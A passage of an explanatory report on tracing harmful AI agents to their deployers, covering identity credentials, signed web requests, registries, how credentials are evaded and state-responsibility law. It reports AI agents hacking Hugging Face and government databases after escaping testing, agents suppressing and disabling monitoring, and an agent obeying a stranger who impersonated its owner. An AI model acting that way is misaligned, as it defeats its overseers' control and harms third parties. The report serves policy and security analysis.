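1. the provider is one it trusts, and the provider's signature on Ines's token is valid;
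2. the agent's own token is genuine;
3. Ines signed the delegation, and the fingerprints match the other two tokens;
4. the delegation has not expired, and Ines has not withdrawn it;
5. the request is within the limits she set.

The site then pays the refund. If the agent also sends abuse to the complaints desk, the company knows which provider vouched for Ines, which account and agent were involved, and that the abuse went beyond the authority she had given. It can block the agent and tell the police which provider to ask. In the harassment campaign, the police had to send a canary to every vendor because nobody knew which one to ask.

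The tokens don't show what Ines told her agent or why it misbehaved. The name "Ines" is also only as reliable as the provider's identity checks. South and colleagues accept an email account as a sufficient link to a person, but anyone can open one under a false name.

They would like model vendors to act as OpenID providers or to work with one. An agent's token would then identify the vendor that has its conversations, which would connect a victim who knows about the harm with the vendor who knows the account. The scheme also works for self-hosted agents, but their deployers would need another provider.

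Limits on an agent's authority are more reliable when ordinary software can enforce them. A list of files or bookings the agent may touch still applies if somebody tricks the language model, whereas an instruction such as "don't reveal sensitive data" depends on how the model interprets it. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into a formal list, which the user then approves. The site also has to enforce the list, since the agent can't be trusted to follow it.

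### Signed web requests and registries

Websites usually recognise bots by their internet addresses or by a name that the bot gives, which any other bot can copy. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a better method. Its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), describes how a bot's operator would publish its keys at a web address. The bot signs each request and includes that address. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature, and then has a verified label it can use to log, slow down or block the bot's requests.

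Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. The signature is meant to let a site recognise a bot it has dealt with before. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new web address, and the draft includes no measures to prevent this.

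The minimum signature covers the name of the receiving site but not the content of the request, so someone who intercepts it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and allow operators to sign more of the request.

A registry adds a description to an agent's label. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), also a draft, defines a card on which operators state their agent's identity, keys, purpose and expected number of requests. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system has a permanent number and a public page that lists, among other things, its underlying model and the human operator linked to it.

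A registry number proves little by itself, since anyone can copy it from the public page. Chan and colleagues point out this weakness in ORCID, which assigns numbers to human researchers. A registry that lists keys avoids the problem, because an agent can prove that an entry is its own. Users still have to take the agent's stated purpose and operator on trust unless someone has checked them.

### Provenance records and checks on customers

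Provenance records describe what an agent has produced or done. The best-known standard for content is C2PA. A program using it attaches a signed statement of origin to a file, such as an image. Whoever receives the file can check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Chan and colleagues note that such a statement can point to an agent's ID but is not an ID itself. Anyone can also remove the statement, and it is lost when someone pastes text from the file into an email.

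A signed log does something similar for actions. If each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, changing an old entry breaks every later link. The owner could still rebuild the whole chain, so somebody outside has to keep dated copies of the fingerprints. In the ferry case, this would have exposed the contractor if he had added a ban on contacting staff after the harassment began. But he could still have written the ban on the first day and given the real order by phone.

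According to Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two American industry coalitions have asked for logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. A log can separate the recorded instruction from the action, but intent still has to be inferred.

Companies that sell computing power or access to models can also check who their customers are. Banks already have to do this under "know your customer" rules, and South and colleagues mention proposals to extend the idea to computing providers. Only the seller learns the customer's identity, so a victim has to find the right seller first. But this is the only one of these schemes that can identify the deployer of an agent that presents no credentials, as long as the deployer rents a model or machines.

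### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage in its work on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft paper from February 2026, proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a separate submission to NIST in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that the identity systems agents rely on are still maturing.

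NIST later used responses to the concept paper in a blog post about weak practices. Many of the problems in the post had troubled identity systems for decades. Booth and three colleagues (2026) published the next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on October 27.

The US government's advice on incidents is voluntary too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers keep evidence, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. Had OpenAI followed such practices in July, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it. But the document only covers agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, so it does not apply to a contractor who orders his agent to harass people.

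The IETF's work is also unfinished. Its *Web Bot Auth* charter scheduled the signature standard to be submitted for approval in April 2026. In September, the working group was on the first version of its own draft, which may be cited only as work in progress.

Some related rules are binding, but they don't require an agent to identify its deployer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is. Banks must check their customers' identities, so an agent that moves money through a bank can usually be traced to an account holder. An agent that only sends messages may never use a bank itself, although its deployer probably pays for it through one.

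### Three ways round a credential

If all these schemes had been in operation when the neighbouring state hired its contractor, he could have declined to present a credential, used someone else's, or obtained a valid one through a shell company or a paid nominee.

| Scheme | No credential | Stolen credential or hijacked agent | Shell company or nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Nothing to look up | Leads to an innocent user | Leads to the nominee, if the ID names anyone |
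| Signed delegation | Nothing to check | Works within its limits until it expires or the owner cancels it | Leads to the nominee who signed |
| Signed web request | The site learns nothing about the sender | Looks like the owner's bot | Leads to a web address the shell company owns |
| Registry | No entry | The entry describes somebody else's agent | An entry with a false purpose |
| Signed log or C2PA record | No record | A valid record in the victim's name | A valid signature on a misleading account |
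| Check on customers | Stops a purchase, unless another seller is lax or he owns the machines | The seller sees an innocent customer | The seller sees a real company |

#### No credential

A missing signature means very little, because most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing from it, including whether the sender is a person or a program. The IETF group's charter excludes techniques for distinguishing people from bots that don't take part. It also covers only web requests, so nobody would expect a signature on Open Strait's emails.

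The agents that broke into Hugging Face operated from a hijacked program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They would have had no reason to present an ID of their own. Even a strict check of Modal's customers would have found only that innocent customer.

#### A stolen credential

Someone who steals a secret key can sign as its owner. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 has already exploited a similar weakness in API keys, operating on stolen ones for a month. Under Meunier and Major's draft, an owner who notices the theft can remove the key from its published list. But sites keep copies of the list and accept the old key until they refresh them, and the draft's sample list allows a copy to last a day. The draft defines no faster way to revoke a key. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing such credentials. These may make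 theft rarer but won't help a site recognise a stolen key.

If the design studio in the ferry case had used a signing key, the contractor could have stolen it along with the studio's account, and the police would have had abusive messages with the studio's valid signature. This could be worse for the studio's owner than an account name in a log, because people tend to treat a signature as proof. Chan and colleagues warn that overreliance on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against users who can't afford to defend themselves, and they don't think investigators should treat an ID as conclusive.

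Delegation limits the damage better than the other schemes. A thief who stole Ines's token could claim only one refund, and only this week. In one of the attacks that Shapira and colleagues carried out, the agent Ash accepted a stranger as its owner because he had copied the owner's display name. The attack would have failed if Ash had obeyed only orders signed with the owner's key.

Identity credentials would not have prevented the attack through the shared document, because Ash was the owner's real agent and would have had real credentials while it followed a stranger's rules. Enterprise Security Tech describes the same danger in companies, where a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments or change contracts and still look legitimate in the audit logs.

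#### A shell company with real papers

The contractor could set up a company called Harbour Listening, with a paid director who has never heard of Open Strait. The company would publish its keys, sign every web request and register its agent for "customer research". It would pass the hosting firm's identity check because its documents are real. The ferry company's checks would all succeed, although the registered purpose is false.

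The police would still be better off than with an anonymous agent, because they would have a company, a bank account and a director who could talk. Evidence of this kind exposes human fronts. But the signatures begin with the director, so the scheme of South and colleagues can trace the action back to him as the person who delegated it, but not to whoever paid him, and that is the person the police need to identify.

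A verified name could even help the sponsor by giving reporters a documented culprit, Harbour Listening. If officials look no further than the first confirmed name, the credential makes Harbour Listening a more effective front.

Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend their IDs because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That gives Ines a good reason to hesitate, but a company that exists for a single campaign has no reputation to protect.

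The value of a credential therefore depends on how well the issuer investigates applicants. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and claimed to verify them, but often made no checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal.

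A careful issuer would probably catch some shell companies but would struggle to catch a paid nominee who has a genuine passport and is willing to lie. The sponsor may also control the issuer. A government that issues passports can issue a valid credential to its own contractor, and foreign websites would then have to decide whether to trust any credential from that country.

### Refusing visitors without papers

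Supporters of credentials can reply that the schemes are still useful when a hostile deployer refuses to take part, because once nearly all honest agents carry credentials, a site can turn away agents that don't. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and it gradually became the norm.

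The reply depends on high adoption, but adoption alone is not enough. Suppose a site gets 69,000 visits a day from people, 30,000 from honest agents and 1,000 from hostile agents without credentials.

| Honest agents with credentials | Hostile share of all visits without credentials | Hostile share if the site can separate people from agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
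| 95% | 1.4% | 40% |

Even at 95 percent adoption, a site that can't tell people from agents would turn away 70,500 legitimate visits to stop 1,000 hostile ones if it refused everyone without a credential. If it could tell them apart and refused only agents without credentials, it would turn away 1,500 legitimate visits. The policy therefore works only if people have some other way to show that they are people.

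Websites usually try to stop bots with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or behavioural check that Chan and colleagues consider unreliable. A "personhood credential" would prove that somebody is a unique human without revealing who, but a paid nominee could lend one to an agent. Sites could instead attract agents to a separate entrance by making it faster and easier to use than the ordinary one. In 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* called this time-sensitive, because agents might soon cope well with websites built for people. Agents have improved a great deal since, so they probably have less incentive to use a separate entrance.

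Sites must also be willing to turn away visitors without credentials, and even supporters of credentials are cautious about this. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that sites still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Commercial sites also lose money when they refuse customers. Participants at the workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology expected platforms to demand strict identification if the law made them liable for what agents do there. Without that liability, platforms may admit unidentified agents to keep the traffic.

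The need for careful issuers conflicts with the need for wide adoption. HTTPS spread partly because a service called Let's Encrypt automated the certificates. It checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is, so a fraudster can get a certificate as easily as a bank. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. That would help bring adoption close to 95 percent, but the credentials would not identify who was responsible. Checking passports and company records is slower and more expensive, and it would leave out many honest users.

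The reply is strongest against people who need many identities. Suppose a verified identity costs €500 and a site blocks it after one complaint. A scammer who used 1,000 identities would pay €500,000, which might make the scam unprofitable. The ferry contractor might need only two or three, and the expense would be trivial for the security service.

His campaign is also too small to stand out. A human could write to forty people in a week, so a social network that demanded credentials only from heavy users would let him through. The ferry company can't refuse emails from strangers either, because some of them are passengers.

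### Who else could use the records

Credentials create records about everybody who uses them, including people who have done nothing wrong. An OpenID provider could see every site that Ines's agent visits and build a detailed picture of her life. South and colleagues suggest giving her a different pseudonym on each site. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed record that she holds herself, revealing only what each site needs to know. Both protect her privacy, but they also make it harder to connect an abusive agent's activities across sites.

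Meunier and Major resolve the conflict in favour of privacy, recommending keys that represent a company or a role rather than an individual person. This is sensible for ordinary web traffic, but it means the scheme backed by large internet companies deliberately leaves out the person an investigator would want to find.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to doxxing, the hostile publication of private details. The fronts in real cases that resemble the ferry case would welcome a database linking agents to their users. Handala has already published private details about its targets. An exile's agent might reveal which opposition groups the exile contacts. Attackers could steal such a database, and a government could demand it.

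People who run their own agents could also be locked out of services or forced to use a commercial vendor. Sites might rank users by whatever information seemed to predict fraud. Chan and colleagues compare this with software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English. If websites distrusted every credential issued in the neighbouring state, its honest citizens would suffer along with the contractor. The IETF group has promised to consider how its standard affects the openness of the web and to avoid creating bottlenecks.

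For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. That scope seems right. Banks and phone companies already identify many of their customers, so agent IDs would reduce privacy less there, and fraud against those customers is common enough to justify the effort. The case for requiring IDs from agents that only read web pages is much weaker.

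Even in those settings, someone has to decide when to reveal a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* does not specify who may request a name held by an intermediary, or under what conditions. An intermediary in the neighbouring state could refuse to give the contractor's name to police in the ferry company's country, but might have to give a dissident's name to the security service that hired the contractor.

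## Legal responsibility and responses when attribution is uncertain

If the police learn the contractor's name, the ferry company's government still has to work out whether the neighbouring state is legally responsible for what he did, and how it may respond while it is unsure.

The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, reports that courts and governments mostly accept the attribution rules as binding custom. A breach can be as hard to establish as attribution. Hostile emails to forty employees of a private company, for example, may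 not violate any obligation between states, even if a state clearly sent them.

### Instructions, direction or control

Proxies fall mainly under Article 8, which makes a state responsible for people outside its government if they carried out the harmful act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Chen and colleagues treat these as three separate grounds for responsibility. A state gives instructions when it orders or requests a particular act, even if the order isn't detailed. Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state guides the group without express orders. The dispute is mostly about control.

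The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, set the stricter test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for its own support and for particular acts it had directed or taken part in, but not for everything the contras did. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) summarises the ruling as finding that even financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not amount to "effective control". Effective control requires the state to control the specific operation from start to finish and be able to stop it.

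In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Under this test, a state has "overall control" of an organised armed group if it pays and equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations, even if it does not direct each act. But the tribunal was deciding whether the war was international, in order to try an individual, and the International Law Commission stressed that this was a different question from state responsibility.

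The ICJ kept its effective control test in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. CCDCOE lists Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway among the states that have expressly applied that test to cyber operations, while the ICRC favours the overall control test. Chen and colleagues consider it premature to say that overall control has become the rule for cyberspace, so a government that relies on it today would have a weak legal basis.

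The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to hacking. Jensen (2018) traces the project to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007, after which CCDCOE brought together groups of legal experts. Rule 15 covers operations by state organs, and Rule 17, which follows Article 8, covers those by non-state actors. The manual records only its experts' opinions and does not bind any state.

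### CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn under both tests

Google's researchers tie the persona CARR to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. If Sandworm's officers carried out an attack themselves and CARR only claimed it, neither test matters, because Article 4 treats the conduct of a state organ as the state's conduct, whatever name the officers used. The tests matter for outsiders, such as the two alleged CARR members whom the US Treasury sanctioned over attacks on water storage facilities in Texas.

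| Public evidence or allegation | Under effective control | Under overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Google ties CARR to Sandworm | A general tie is not enough | Relevant, but officers must also have helped to plan CARR's activities |
| CARR announced one attack before Sandworm had finished it | Good evidence of coordination on that attack only | Some evidence of joint planning |
| US prosecutors allege that the Russian government backed CARR | Backing is not control | Not enough if it consisted only of money and tools |
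| Two alleged members attacked Texas water facilities | Needs evidence that officers controlled those attacks | Could be attributable without that evidence |

On this evidence, Russia probably isn't legally responsible for the Texas attacks under the effective control test. The overall control test brings it closer to responsibility, but only if CARR counts as an organised armed group. That test was designed for militias and is a poor fit for a Telegram channel with a few hackers. Chen and colleagues make the same objection about loose hacker collectives in general. A court might see evidence that isn't public.

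### When the proxy uses an agent

If a security service runs an agent itself, Article 4 applies directly. Nayak and colleagues point out that neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a person or a machine performed the act. It would be a weak defence for a government to say that its agent got out of control, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders, provided that they acted in an official capacity. An agent is not an official, but the officers who started it are, and their carelessness is also attributable to the state.

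The government might instead plead force majeure, arguing that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligation. Under Article 23, it can't do so if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. After the accidents of 2026, anyone who deploys a hacking agent would find it hard to argue that they had not accepted some risk.

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, which automated systems make hard to find. They discuss automated defences, which may block or reroute traffic in another country without anyone deciding to. Their point holds for obligations that forbid acts done with a certain purpose, but the attribution articles contain no general requirement of intent. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*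 (International Law Blog, 2026) describes a growing reliance on objective criteria instead, such as whether the state's conduct caused the harm and whether the state could have foreseen it.

A state can avoid responsibility more easily by using a contractor than by using its own officers. If the security service told a contractor to harass ferry workers, the harassment is attributable to the state whether he wrote the messages himself or had an agent write them. But the state is not responsible for what private people do beyond their instructions, as it would be if its own officers exceeded theirs. When the contractor uses an agent, there are two points at which the harm can go beyond what was ordered. The service may have told the contractor only to win support for its claim to the waters, and the agent may have turned his instructions into harassment.

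A careful sponsor might therefore give vague orders on purpose. This may not protect the state, because instructions need not be detailed and a judge could conclude that everyone expected harassment. Article 8 also covers conduct under a state's control. If the service supplied the servers and the model, it could stop the agent at any moment. That power is part of effective control, but the service would still have to control the operation itself. The state would answer even for a contractor's excesses if domestic law gave him governmental powers (Article 5) or if he depended on the state so completely that he was in effect one of its organs. Neither is likely for a man paid in secret to run one campaign.

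A tolerated group gives the state the most protection. According to Chen and colleagues, sympathy, encouragement, funding, tools, shelter and tolerance are all insufficient under Article 8. These exclusions may become a bigger problem as agents improve. The contras needed training and help with planning, and both left evidence of American involvement. A state that gives a patriotic club a capable agent supplies much of the skill in a single handover and can then avoid further contact. There would be a good argument that officers had given instructions if they had already put a list of targets into the agent, but not if the club chose its own targets.

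Likewise, the club's attacks aren't attributable to a state merely because its government negligently failed to notice the club or let it steal an agent from a badly protected state laboratory. Praising the attacks afterwards isn't enough either. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it clearly "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. Chen and colleagues think this requires an explicit statement at the highest level, so a president calling the hackers patriots would not be enough.

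Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language for agents that states deploy. A state would be responsible for harm its agent caused while acting within the limits the state had authorised, even if no human chose the target. It would not be responsible if it could show that it had kept a high level of human control and that the agent had acted outside its programmed limits. The first rule usefully restates Article 4. The exception seems to be a mistake, because it would give states a defence they lack under Article 7 when their officers exceed instructions.

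### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

A government that cannot connect the contractor to the security service may still have a claim against the neighbouring state for letting him operate. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible in the *Corfu Channel* case because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. In the Bosnian case of 2007, the court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although it was not responsible for the genocide itself.

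Lawyers call the general duty "due diligence". It requires a state to make a reasonable effort, but not to guarantee a result. Under Rules 6 and 7 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state that knows of a cyber operation from its territory must take feasible measures to stop it if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. This is close to Healey's call for governments to hold nations responsible for major attacks from their territory.

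The duty suits cases involving AI agents because nobody has to prove who gave the order. It would apply to the neighbouring state, and to the country where the contractor rented his server once somebody had told its government. But the distress of forty employees may not be serious enough to trigger it. A state that breaches the duty is responsible only for its own failure to act, so the ferry company's government could demand that the state stop the contractor but could not treat it as the attacker.

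Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN expert group listed a version of it among voluntary norms. The Netherlands considers it binding, while Britain and New Zealand have said they do not yet see a binding rule specific to cyberspace. The European members of Chen's team believe a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its infrastructure. Some scholars would go further and make the state where an attack originated prove its innocence, but neither half of the team thinks current law supports this.

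The OpenAI incidents are a possible test of state responsibility. California alleges that the company's agents broke into foreign government databases containing health information. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and nobody has suggested that the US government directed the agents. A foreign government could argue at most that the United States failed to stop activity it knew about, but in July even OpenAI did not recognise what its agents had done.

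### How much proof is enough

International law has no single standard of proof for any of these claims. Chen and colleagues list two standards besides the preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which American courts use. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it, while clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable. For exceptionally grave accusations such as genocide, the ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence, which comes close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

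The choice of standard of proof matters a great deal when a claim depends on several links. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that the contractor ran the agent, 90 percent sure that if so he was working for the security service, and 70 percent sure that if both are true the service told him to harass people. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60 percent. That would satisfy a preponderance standard but not a clear and convincing one.

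Most scholars favour a sliding scale, like the one Lin describes for national leaders, in which more severe responses require stronger evidence. Governments have been vague about how much evidence each response requires. The Czech Republic wants "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Germany "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard. The Chinese members of Chen's team think a state must meet some minimum standard of evidence before it acts alone. The European members say the law sets no such standard outside court, but a state that blames the wrong party may itself break the law.

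According to CCDCOE, most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act even if its attribution was reasonable. On this view, a government misled by convincing forged evidence would still be responsible for its countermeasures.

Investigators often get evidence from inside the accused state by breaking into computers there. The Chinese members think such evidence should not, in principle, support a public accusation. The European members would let the victim use it, though the victim would remain responsible for the intrusion. The ICJ faced a similar question in *Corfu Channel*, after the British navy swept the minefield without Albania's permission. The court condemned the sweep but relied on what the navy had found.

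According to Chen and colleagues, no state that has published its legal position accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public attribution, though Russia has said states should not blame others publicly without supplying technical evidence. A public accusation is mainly a political act. It may win allies or embarrass the sponsor, but it can't justify countermeasures unless the conduct is also legally attributable. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, as quoted in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, calls the mere origin of an operation in government infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state. This caution makes even more sense now that strangers can hijack agents.

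### When the deployer is known

Courts can do much more against a company that has admitted deploying an agent. On August 24, 2026, Alabama Attorney General Marshall announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama had already joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

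California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The state does not claim that anyone at OpenAI ordered an attack. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

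Under this approach, California does not need to establish which of the four explanations for a harmful act is correct if it can show that the testing was unsafe. But these are allegations, and OpenAI has yet to answer them in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

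California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A government may therefore struggle to get records even from a known deployer on its own territory. Some of the records may also be incomplete, since Boone reports that OpenAI discovered in the autumn that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

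Individual deployers are harder to prosecute because prosecutors often have to prove intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability for users of agents where the risk is common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the user intended the harm. It would reserve offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Strict liability would cover a contractor who blames his agent, but it would not help when the contractor cannot be found. It could also punish ordinary users for agent behaviour they did not understand.

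### Agents that nobody owns

An agent may also have no deployer left to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, the usual approach of looking for a responsible person fails.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could treat some AI agents as maritime law treats ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides abroad behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not defend the case, the court can have the ship sold to pay the victims. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

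The idea would work best for agents that hold money and have a registered identity or some other fixed address. It would do little about Open Strait's agent, which has no money and which, unlike a ship, the contractor could copy to another server. A sponsor could also abuse the idea by setting up an agent with a small balance, declaring it ownerless and letting it take the blame. Courts would therefore need to keep looking for a human owner even after seizing the agent's assets. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* rejects criminal responsibility for agents altogether because it is hard to give them traceable identities and to establish what they intended.

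### What each response requires

The available responses differ greatly in how much a government or victim has to know before using them.

| Response | What the responder needs to establish | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Which addresses or accounts send the messages | Shuts out innocent users of the same address |
| Account closure | Which vendor account the agent uses | Cuts off a customer whose key somebody stole |
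| Domain seizure | That somebody used the domain for a crime (probable cause, in the United States) | Takes down a lawful site |
| Reward for information | That an attack happened, and roughly whom to ask about | Attracts false tips |
| Sanctions | A named person or organisation, to a standard that the government sets | Freezes the assets of the wrong party |
| Indictment | A named person, with probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Accuses an innocent person |
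| Countermeasures | A state that is legally responsible, and the obligation it breached | Makes the victim state a wrongdoer |

The first three responses act on things rather than people. The FBI could seize Handala's domains without catching any of its operators. These measures interrupt an operation but have little effect on its sponsor. A reward, by contrast, is a way to get the missing evidence. It could tempt the contractor, his accountant or somebody in the security service to inform, and it works just as well when an AI agent did the hacking.

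Sanctions are the most practical way to penalize a sponsor. A government can impose them without a trial, and the US Treasury can rely on classified evidence that the target never sees. That makes them quick, but outsiders can't easily check whether the target is the right one. An indictment gives the accused a chance to see the evidence in court, though few will travel to a country that has charged them.

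Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim state takes to make another state stop its wrongdoing, such as disrupting that state's servers or suspending a treaty obligation. They require the most proof. Governments often avoid this requirement by choosing unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, which require only enough confidence to accept the political consequences of being wrong.

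### Resilience or a name

Just Security recommends several layers of defence against autonomous hacking agents: delaying malicious groups' access to them, fixing weaknesses before the agents find them, and detecting and disrupting their activity. These defences need little attribution because they work against a state, a criminal or a runaway experiment, so it is reasonable to ask how much effort further attribution deserves. However, small utilities, hospitals and volunteer software projects already struggle to keep up with defence. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-generated ones. Csernatoni and Pawlak also want the EU to monitor autonomous systems while they run, because EU rules assume human operators and software that does not change.

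Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or researchers had attributed to states. Technical attribution was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. They found that no state had been held accountable for the NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, also sees important limits on how far international law can constrain or punish cyber proxies.

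A list of attacks that happened is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because it leaves out attacks that governments called off for fear of exposure. Nobody can count those, so the list does not show whether naming states deters attacks.

Relying on resilience alone also leaves victims to pay for everything. California argues against OpenAI that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments, and the same argument applies to a security service's campaign. Some harms are also hard to defend against. The ferry company cannot make its employees indifferent to threats the way a utility can repair its software. Promises between states need attribution too. Just Security calls for governments to commit not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems, but such a commitment would mean little if nobody could tell who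 had broken it.

The stronger case is for spending on defence first and saving expensive attribution work for campaigns that cause serious damage or recur. Deterrence should work better on companies like OpenAI, which have assets, customers and a legal address, than on a security service that expects to deny involvement. In the ferry case, the government could begin by formally notifying the neighbouring state and the country that hosts the server, without accusing anyone of ordering the campaign. If the messages continued, neither government could plausibly claim that it had not known about them.
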